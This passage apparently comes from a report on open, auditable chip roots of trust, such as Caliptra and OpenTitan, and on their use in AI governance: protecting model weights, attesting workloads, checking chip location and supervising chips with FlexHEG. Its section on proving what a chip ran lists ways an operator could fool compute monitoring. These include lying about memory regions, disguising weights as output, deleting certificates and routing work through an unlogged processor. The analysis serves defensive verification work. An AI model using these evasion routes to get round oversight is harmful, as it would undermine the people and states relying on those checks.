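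Bryankel argues that one common design lets companies concentrate their reviewers and defences on it. Whether this outweighs the risk of a shared flaw depends on what a buyer fears most. Suppose ten vendors each design their own root of trust, and each design has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. On average 10% of vendors are vulnerable, and the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. If they instead share a design, and the extra scrutiny cuts the chance of a serious flaw to 2%, the average share of vulnerable vendors falls to 2%, but the chance that all ten are vulnerable at once rises to 2%.

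A company that owns a few servers should prefer the shared design. A cloud provider has more reason to worry about all its servers failing together, especially as the S.O.L.I.D. purchasing requirements make Caliptra the preferred root of trust, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The provider can reduce this risk by requiring approval from a second root of trust with a different design, as Apple does for its servers in Google's data centres. Using products from two vendors doesn't reduce the risk if both contain the same Caliptra code.

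### One audit for many buyers

Cloud companies used to commission separate reviews of the same supplier's firmware. The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme has the supplier pay for one review that all its customers can use. Under the project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), a technical committee approves the reviewing firms, based mainly on sample reports, and new firms serve a year's probation. A reviewer can't be controlled by a company it audits or have ties to a firm that sells exploits.

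The device vendor picks a reviewer, and they agree on the scope of the review. Scope 1 covers the code and attacks from outside the device, Scope 2 adds the boundaries between the device's internal parts, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks such as fault injection. The reviewer reads the source, the vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes. The full report usually stays confidential. The reviewer also signs a short, machine-readable public report that lists the remaining vulnerabilities, their severity and a hash of the firmware.

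That hash makes the report useful after the audit is over. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*, a Microsoft post from 2024, describes how a customer can use it with Caliptra:

1. The customer asks the device for an attestation, which includes a hash of each piece of firmware.
2. It compares the hashes with the vendor's list of genuine releases.
3. It looks for the same hashes in the published S.A.F.E. reports and checks the reviewer's signature.
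4. It applies its own rule, such as refusing firmware with any known flaw of medium severity or above.

A thief with the vendor's signing key could sign malicious firmware but would have no reviewer's report to match it, so the customer could reject the firmware at step 3.

A bad release can get through in several ways. The reviewer reads source code, but the hash identifies a compiled file, so someone has to confirm that the file was built from that source, for instance with a reproducible build. Vendors can also keep a flaw out of the short report while they fix it, typically for up to 90 days. During that time, a customer's automatic rule could accept firmware that the vendor knows is unsafe.

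A vendor cannot fail an OCP S.A.F.E. review. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that a review shows only that approved experts examined the product in a standard way. The vendor decides whether to publish the result, although a reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor withheld too much information. S.O.L.I.D. now fills part of this gap by setting requirements for the reviewers to check, and it obliges vendors who follow it to publish.

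NCC Group (2023) assigned two consultants to review Caliptra's own firmware, for a total of 30 person-days. The team found one new issue while checking the developers' fixes. The developers had corrected everything in the report by mid-October 2023, four months before Caliptra 1.0 came out. MacDonald and colleagues later collected 34 security-relevant bugs that maintainers had fixed in Caliptra's core firmware, some of them probably in newer code. An audit is therefore worth having for each release, as S.A.F.E. requires, but it doesn't replace continuous testing.

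Public announcements identify at least six published reports. Microsoft mentioned early ones from AMD and the memory maker SK hynix, the Caliptra review is the third, and the firmware company AMI (2025) counts two of its own. The sixth covers a hardware block. EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity’s PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* (2026) reports that the reviewer Tetrel examined the block for vulnerability to physical attacks and rated both of its findings 1.0 out of 10 for severity. The true number of reports is probably much higher, since a vendor needs a new one for each firmware release. Any unpublished reviews would add to the total. By 2024, eight firms were approved to carry out reviews.

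The hardware report identifies the block by its code repository. Buyers can't measure a finished chip and look up the result the way they can with firmware, so they have to trust that the chipmaker used the reviewed version. The separate audits for the Caliptra trademark reduce this reliance on trust, because Tetrel and other approved firms also check how a vendor built Caliptra into its product.

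### A public record of every release

A signature on a firmware release doesn't show whether everyone gets the same release. OpenTitan's boot process lets the Silicon Creator sign code for one particular chip. This is useful for repairs, but a government could order the Silicon Creator to sign a backdoored version for a single target, and nobody else would see it.

Transparency logs make such releases visible. Anyone can read a log, and its operator can add entries but can't change or remove one without leaving evidence. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose website certificates that an authority should not have issued.

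The evidence comes from a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log contains four firmware packages, whose hashes are A, B, C and D. The log combines them in pairs until one value, the root, covers them all:

```
              R = H(E, F)
             /           \
      E = H(A, B)     F = H(C, D)
       /     \         /     \
      A       B       C       D
```

The log's operator signs R and publishes it. To show that the third package is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of just D and E. The customer then does three calculations:

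1. Hash the package to get C.
2. Combine C with D to get F.
3. Combine E with F to get R, and compare it with the signed root.

If someone has altered the package, C changes, and so do F and R. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million packages contains about 20 hashes.

The same structure lets users check that the operator hasn't altered earlier entries. When four more packages arrive, their hashes form a second tree with its own root, G, and the new root of the whole log is H(R, G). Anyone who kept R can ask for G and confirm that the new root includes the original four packages unchanged.

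An operator could still keep two logs and show the second only to the target. To catch this, people in different places have to compare the roots they receive. Someone also has to read the log, because the log itself only preserves evidence. A vendor can watch it for releases it never made, and researchers can examine unfamiliar ones.

Microsoft already runs a ledger of this kind. Its *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes the ledger as a central part of Azure's confidential cloud services, meant to work alongside Caliptra and S.A.F.E. audits. The ledger follows a supply-chain standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing. In a design shown to the IETF, the ledger issues a receipt containing a signed root and the intermediate hashes, as in the example above.

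A proposal from 2026 would make these records more detailed. A server's management controller normally gets its firmware as one signed image, which may contain many software packages. If one package changes, the vendor has to sign the whole image again, and attestation can't show which package is different. Phadke, of Microsoft, and Zimmerle, of the company KonaSense, proposed treating each package separately. CHIPS Alliance listed their talk for October 2026 and describes two linked parts:

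- When a developer publishes a package, it gets its own entry in a public log, under a name derived from its hash. The proposal builds on S.A.F.E. reports and vendors' lists of genuine releases.
- When the server starts, it measures each package and combines the measurements in a hash tree. The boot signature covers the root of this tree, and the server's TPM records it. The server can then prove that a particular package was part of what it started.

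If researchers found a flaw in one version of a networking package, an operator could check which servers had started it. The boot process could also refuse an old version of a single package. The planned demonstration would use Yocto, a tool for building embedded Linux systems, but the programme doesn't mention any product that uses the idea.

A maker could log the hash of a chip's layout file just as easily. This would stop the maker from later showing auditors a different file, but a buyer still couldn't compute the hash from the chip. To check that the chips match the file, a laboratory would have to image samples and compare the images with the layout.

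### Reporting flaws that nobody can remove

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the maintainers, who prepare a fix, and both publish the details after an agreed period. Chip projects use the same procedure. According to CHIPS Alliance, the Caliptra project can assign official CVE numbers to its own vulnerabilities, which helps chipmakers track a flaw through their products.

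The difference comes after publication. The best available repair depends on the location of the flaw:

| Location | Repair for existing chips | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Updatable firmware | Install a new release and block the old one | Devices that nobody updates |
| Boot ROM | Use the chip's patch fuses, if it has any, or protect the route to the flaw | The flaw itself, in chips without a suitable patch |
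| RTL | Stop using the faulty circuit and do its job in software | Slower operation, or no repair if boot depends on the circuit |
| Factory secret or certificate | Revoke it and, where possible, create a new identity | Verifiers with old revocation lists |

Huang uses the third option on Baochip-1x, where his software avoids the AES circuit that a reader questioned. The Caliptra flaw CVE-2026-11835 is in the second row. Chips with the affected ROM will keep the flaw, but an attacker must first compromise a neighbouring controller to exploit it, so operators can reduce the risk by securing that controller's firmware. They can find the affected machines by checking each chip's ROM hash.

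Some hardware flaws can be fixed only by replacing the device. After Roche's attack on Infineon's chips, Yubico already had newer YubiKey firmware with a different cryptographic library, but owners of older keys could not install it because YubiKeys don't accept firmware updates. They had to buy a new key or accept the risk.

Even when a patch exists, it moves slowly through the supply chain. Anthropic expects the EDK II fix to take months to reach deployed machines. The open-source project has to release it, the firmware company has to add it to its own version, the server maker has to test it, and the operator has to install it. A 90-day embargo may end before most owners can install the fix.

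Hardware maintainers also have to decide whom to warn about a bug before disclosing it publicly. A chipmaker a week from tape-out urgently needs to know about an RTL bug, but each additional company told makes a leak more likely, and a public fix shows attackers where to look. There is no good solution for chips already in service, though keeping a bug secret would leave their owners unable to protect themselves.

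### Who decides, and who pays

OpenTitan depends on member companies, which contribute money and engineers and have a say in the project through its governing bodies. lowRISC also sells consultancy and technical support, and it bases its plans for the security blocks on the interests of existing and potential partners. A feature that ordinary users want but no partner will pay for, such as packaging that lets them inspect the chip, could therefore be delayed for a long time.

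Caliptra takes contributions from a wider community, but its founders make the main decisions. Anyone can attend the meetings, and anyone who signs a free contributor agreement can submit code. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA make up the technical committee, which settles major issues by a three-quarters vote, so three members can overrule the fourth and any two can block a change. The committee also controls the trademark rules.

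| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Host | lowRISC, a non-profit company | CHIPS Alliance, an industry group |
| Main decisions | A governing board and technical committee | The four founding companies |
| Main resources | Members' money and engineers, and lowRISC's paid services | Engineers from the founders and other companies |
| Use of the design | Free to all | Free to all, with conditions for using the trademark |

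Users of open-source software who dislike the maintainers' decisions can copy the code and start a rival project, called a fork. Caliptra's Apache licence also allows this. But a fork could not use the Caliptra trademark and might not satisfy cloud companies, so few chipmakers would risk millions on one. Caliptra's four founders therefore have more power than the maintainers of most open-source programs.

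Projects without such sponsors are more fragile. Efabless put designs from many customers on the same wafers, which let students and small companies share the cost of a production run. It shut down in March 2025 after running out of money, while some customers were still waiting for chips. Its customers needed another company to deal with the factory, whereas users of a code-hosting company that closes can upload their copies elsewhere the same day.

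Others have since taken over most of what it did. ChipFoundry revived its shared runs on SkyWater's process, and wafer.space offers runs on GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process. Tiny Tapeout, which combines many small designs on one chip, moved to other providers, including IHP. These services could restart fairly quickly because the tools and factory files were open. Openness can help a community recover in this way, but manufacturing still needs funding.

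### Releases that cost millions

A software project can correct a faulty release the same day, but for a chip on an advanced process, a new set of masks can cost millions of dollars and the first samples take months to arrive. OpenTitan's developers keep improving the design, but a Chromebook owner gets only the changes made in time for the production chip, plus later firmware updates. Contributors can test new RTL on an FPGA and catch many ordinary mistakes, but the FPGA can't reproduce the finished chip's analogue circuits or its resistance to laser attacks.

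Volunteers are less effective in open hardware than in open software. Someone who finds a bug in a program can fix it, compile the result and use it immediately. Someone who fixes a bug in Earl Grey has to hope that a company includes the fix in its next chip, and then buy that chip. Precursor's owners are an exception because they can recompile its processor for its FPGA.

An open-source licence can't guarantee that a whole chip is open. OpenTitan and Caliptra use a permissive licence, so a chipmaker can change the RTL and keep the changes secret. A stricter licence could require the chipmaker to publish its modified RTL, as the GPL does for software. It still could not force a foundry to open its cell library or process, because the foundry developed those independently and the RTL's licence doesn't cover them. In practice, large customers have more influence than the licence. If a cloud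 company refuses to buy chips without a published audit, its suppliers have a reason to pay for one.

### The contributor who waited two years

All these practices assume that the people running a project are honest. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft software engineer, noticed that remote logins to a test computer took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a small open-source compression library included in most versions of Linux. Someone had added a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines.

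The culprit used the name Jia Tan and had contributed useful work since 2021. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and eventually published the altered releases. Most of the malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so people who read only the repository would have missed it.

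Chip projects also contain test data, scripts and automatically generated code where a backdoor could be hidden. An attacker prepared to wait two years could submit a change just before tape-out, when engineers are busy and late fixes are common. Caliptra's official RTL hashes would not help if a maintainer had put the backdoor in the official version, because they only show whether a chipmaker's copy matches that version.

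OpenTitan and Caliptra are harder to infiltrate than a software library with one tired maintainer, because companies employ many of their contributors and several people review the code. AI tools also check some of the changes. But an employee can be malicious or under pressure too, and each company may assume that another has reviewed the code closely.

Openness did help once Freund became suspicious. He could read the source, identify the cause and warn others before the altered releases reached most stable versions of Linux. Distributors then went back to an older version. A hardware backdoor that waits for a secret value might never cause a slowdown that raises suspicion, and if someone found it after manufacture, the chips already made could not be reverted to an earlier design.

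### Buterin's case for checking as well as publishing

In his 2025 essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that people increasingly depend on computers for their health, money and political life, so they need systems that are both open and verifiable, from the applications down to the hardware. Publishing a chip's design lets experts look for backdoors, but it doesn't let users check that their chips match the design. Verification can confirm that a chip matches its maker's files, but if those files are secret, they may contain a backdoor that outsiders can't look for.

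The strongest objection to requiring chips that users can inspect is that hardly anyone will inspect them. Someone who photographs a chip with an infrared camera still relies on other people's reference images and software, and on experts who understand the RTL. If users have to trust experts anyway, a laboratory could audit a closed chip under a non-disclosure agreement and spare its maker the cost of opening its design. The requirement would also rule out the fastest processors, which can't be checked with available methods without destroying them.

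This reply is convincing for a rented server, because its users never see the machine and need good auditors and attestation more than a camera. The reply is weaker for a device that holds someone's private keys, where an older, slower chip is often fast enough. One curious owner could expose a backdoor that is in every unit. Because the design is open, that owner can publish evidence for others to reproduce, while a laboratory bound by a non-disclosure agreement may have to keep its findings private.

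## What could auditable chips do for the security and governance of AI?

An auditable root of trust can already help a company protect its AI models from theft, and it can help show roughly where a chip is. It's harder to prove what a chip has computed, because a root of trust checks the firmware that starts the chip, not the work the chip does afterwards. The hardest case is an agreement between rival states, in which one side may have designed the chips the other runs.

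### Keeping a model's weights secret

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. A company that rents computers can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to a machine that passes attestation:

1. The company uploads the encrypted weights and keeps the key on a server of its own.
2. The rented machine starts, and its root of trust signs the measurements of its firmware.
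3. The company's server checks the certificates and measurements. If they are right, it sends the key in a form that only that machine can decrypt.
4. The machine decrypts the weights in memory that confidential computing protects.

A thief who copies the stored files gets only encrypted data, and a machine with altered firmware never gets the key. But the accelerator has to compute with decrypted weights, so an attacker can still exploit a bug in the approved software or tap the hardware, as TEE.fail demonstrated. The company also has to vet its staff and limit how much data can leave the building.

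Smaller software would be easier to audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have tens of thousands of lines of code, while Linux has millions. One security expert interviewed for the paper thought that a hypervisor such as KVM would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

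Caliptra's developers are also working on a design in which Caliptra supplies the keys for a chip's memory and network encryption through hardware alone, so that firmware would have fewer chances to leak them. CHIPS Alliance scheduled a talk on the design for October 2026.

### Proving what a chip ran

A customer may want proof that a cloud company ran the model it promised, and a regulator may want proof that a developer released the same model it tested. A root of trust can show which system software started. That software then has to observe the workload and sign a certificate stating, for example, that particular code and data produced a particular model. According to Baker and colleagues, a limited version of such certificates is already open source. The UK AI Security Institute has also tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. This technique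 can let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways an operator could cheat. The operator has to declare which parts of memory hold the weights and the training data, and could lie. It could also disguise the weights of a forbidden model as ordinary output and send them out of the data centre. To catch this, the system software would have to check the code and the movement of data inside the cluster, but doing so reliably is an open research problem.

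The operator could also delete a certificate. To make this detectable, chips could keep a secure count of the certificates they have issued, or an inspector could compare the computing time the certificates cover with the total the chips could provide. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 6.5 million, the operator has to explain the other 700,000, the output of about 970 chips over the same 30 days.

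A third trick is to add a processor that keeps no logs and have it send instructions to the chips that do. To prevent this, the chips would have to check one another's certificates before exchanging data.

### How a delay reveals a location

US export rules limit which countries can receive advanced AI chips, so officials want to know whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. In a "ping" check, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets the signed reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Shenzhen.

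A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so relaying the message through Singapore doesn't help. But the smuggler can extract the chip's key and answer from an approved location, so the location check depends on the root of trust keeping that key secret. It also needs trusted servers near the data centre, because a slow reply may only mean a busy network.

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, already does a rough version of this. PC Guide reports that it estimates a GPU's location from the delay to Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as looking up an internet address. Nvidia introduced the service as optional, with open-source software that customers install themselves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. The service covers more than 100,000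 GPUs, but Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite.

Congress may make such checks a legal duty. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose pings or settle for periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because smugglers who know the date can move the evidence. The point is sound, though Rehman has no legal training. Inspectors should also have each chip sign a random number, since serial numbers on a label are easy to copy.

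The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to impose its own location checks, which supports his account, at least for rough location tracking.

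On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for companies to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The text borrows language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it within days.

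Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip, because a customer in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

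### China's questions about the H20

A chip feature that reassures the exporting country can alarm the importing one. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator told Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentioned US lawmakers' calls for location tracking. It also cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

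Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoor for remote access or control. Days later, it also denied that they contain kill switches (Sun, 2025, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips*). According to CPO Magazine, Nvidia used the Clipper Chip as a warning in its blog post. This 1990s US government encryption chip had a built-in way for officials to read messages.

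China could have proved its accusation by shutting down an H20 remotely in front of witnesses. Nvidia had a harder task, because it had to show that something was absent, and documents from the accused company can't do that. Better evidence was possible, at rising cost:

- Chinese engineers could run H20s on an isolated network and record everything they send. This would expose routine location reports but not a function that waits for a secret command.
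- Nvidia could let a laboratory read the firmware's source, rebuild it and compare the result with the firmware on the chips. This would leave only the hardware in doubt.
- The laboratory could also review the RTL and compare it with H20s that it picked at random from deliveries. But imaging just the standard cells of a large processor would keep one microscope busy for years.

An open root of trust in the H20 would not have settled the dispute, since a hidden circuit could be elsewhere on the chip. The two sides may also have meant different things by "tracking". Anyone who can send a message to a chip and time its signed reply can estimate its location without a backdoor. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a service that only reads data and includes no hardware tracking or kill switch.

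Even while the dispute is unresolved, Chinese operators can protect themselves by keeping the chips off the internet, which makes a remote command much harder to deliver. But offline chips also can't respond to a location check.

### A chip that both sides can accept

An international agreement on AI would make this conflict permanent. Suppose two states agree to test their most powerful models before releasing them. According to Baker and colleagues, each would have to check that the other's declared work follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres.

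If state A designed the chips in state B's data centres, B will worry that A can spy on them or switch them off. A will worry that B has tampered with them so that they report only permitted work. If B designed the chips, A's problem is worse, because the false reports could be part of the design. Secrecy can't satisfy both sides. A published design at least lets both examine the same RTL, but each then needs evidence about everything that the other controls:

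| What an untrusted designer could do | What Baker and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|
| Hide a backdoor in the design | Check the design itself, as well as whether the silicon matches it |
| Sign malicious firmware | Revoke the designer's key |
| Supply false "known good" measurements | Create the reference values jointly, by emulating a proper start-up in a confidential environment |
| Understate the chip's speed, to leave room for hidden work | Compare it with known chips, or scan the circuits and count the operations per clock cycle |

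An agreement between two states could provide a stronger control than revocation by building on Caliptra's vendor and owner signatures. Each state would hold one of the two signing keys, so that neither could change the firmware alone. This would also let either state block an urgent security fix.

### Stripping a hundred chips at once

Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so stripping and photographing them one by one is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest working in parallel. A laboratory could take 100 copies of the chip, strip each down to a different layer and photograph them all at once. It could also examine several samples of each layer at the same time and use microscopes with many beams. Machines that write the masks for chip factories already have 260,000 beams.

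Examining different layers on different chips in parallel saves time but uses up more chips. If a rival has altered one layer in 1% of the chips in a delivery, the laboratory has to examine that layer in 299 chips to have a 95% chance of catching the change. It needs 299 chips in total if it strips each one completely, but 29,900 if it takes only one of the 100 layers from each chip. At $30,000 per accelerator, the price Baker and colleagues use, the chips cost about $9 million with the first method and about $900 million with the second. If every chip has the same alteration, the second method needs only 100 chips, which cost about $3 million.

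They also suggest scanning only the security module. A block the size of Caliptra is about 3,200 times smaller than an 800-square-millimetre processor. But the module could match its public design perfectly while the processor starts from some other circuit without using the module. The laboratory therefore has to trace the module's connections into the closed part of the chip and confirm that nothing bypasses it. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with its source code as a problem that still needs research.

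### FlexHEG, a supervisor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal for AI hardware that can enforce rules as well as report on them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set it out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), written for ARIA, a British government research funder. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data. The supervisor could count operations, limit the size of a training dataset or allow only licensed work. "Flexible" means the parties could update the rules as AI changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for an open-source design that outsiders can audit, and considers ways to modify accelerators, from new software to custom hardware.

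*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) described FlexHEGs as conceptual. It is unclear whether anyone has built a complete prototype since then.

The amount of data is a serious obstacle. AI chips exchange data with their memory and with each other at terabytes per second, over connections that are proprietary or sealed inside the package. Data is easier to intercept between servers, where it moves at around 100 gigabytes per second, but a device there captures less of what each chip does. Even at that speed, a complete recording would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the device would have to analyse the data immediately or keep only a random sample.

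### Who could switch the chips off?

Any monitoring feature gives attackers a new target. If chips need a regular licence to keep working, anyone who steals the licensing key or blocks the licences could control or stop a whole country's AI. The industry's record is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust products. They also noted in 2025 that Nvidia's GPUs had no section used only for security and relied on a processor that also had other functions. A feature that only reports is safer than one that can also shut down the chip, though it can still leak information.

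Governments could misuse the same features without breaking into anything. The country that issues licences could withhold them in an unrelated trade dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a milder scheme, in which the monitored state issues its own licences from a few known chips and the other state watches the messages. The other state would see how many chips are running but couldn't stop them. A rival seems much more likely to agree to this scheme, because it would give up only information.

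Better design can't fix chips that have already been sold. Replacing 4 million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia has sold many more since 2023. Some checks don't require new chips. Fleet Intelligence adds rough location checks through software, and a data centre can fit monitoring devices to its network cables. But a chip with a flawed boot ROM or no protected key will keep that weakness until its owner retires it. States would also have to find the old chips, since a hidden data centre could use them without a licence.

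### Which part should be open?

| Design | What it could do | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open block inside a closed accelerator | Check firmware, hold keys and identify the chip | Closed circuits can bypass or mislead it | Feasible now |
| Separate auditable module | Hold keys and keep records on a chip that both sides can inspect | It sees only the data that reaches it | Feasible now for keys; monitoring needs research |
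| Fully open accelerator | Let outsiders review every circuit | Nobody can yet check that the silicon matches | Long-term research |

An open block is the best choice for a company that trusts its chip supplier but worries about hackers and dishonest staff. Caliptra is available, adds very little area to a chip and supports the attestation that weight protection needs. A national regulator could also reasonably rely on an open block, because it can order an audit of the surrounding chip and punish a company that lies. An open block isn't enough for a rival state, which would have to trust all the closed circuits around it.

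For rival states, a separate module is more promising. It can use an older manufacturing process and packaging that allows infrared inspection, as Huang proposed for important keys. It should also cost far less than an accelerator, so a laboratory can afford to destroy thousands of samples. Each state could supply its own module, and the host could keep both off the internet so that neither can transmit secrets to the state that supplied it.

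The module's weakness is speed. The kind of chip Huang proposes can encrypt about 10 gigabits per second, while a fast server connection carries about 800. If the module monitored traffic at a similar rate, it could examine only about 1% of it. That sample might reveal a months-long training run, but researchers haven't yet shown that an operator couldn't disguise it.

A fully open accelerator would remove the closed circuits that limit the other two designs. AI agents can already prove properties of large designs, so reviewing the RTL may become easier. Manufacturing is the bigger obstacle. A competitive accelerator needs a leading foundry, whose files are secret, and its transistors are too small and numerous for a laboratory to check them all. The designer would also have to reveal valuable designs to competitors, which few companies would do unless a government or a very large customer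 insisted.

If rival states wanted an agreement soon, they would have to rely mainly on people to verify it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence the most readily available methods, but it is uncertain how well these would work against a state determined to cheat.
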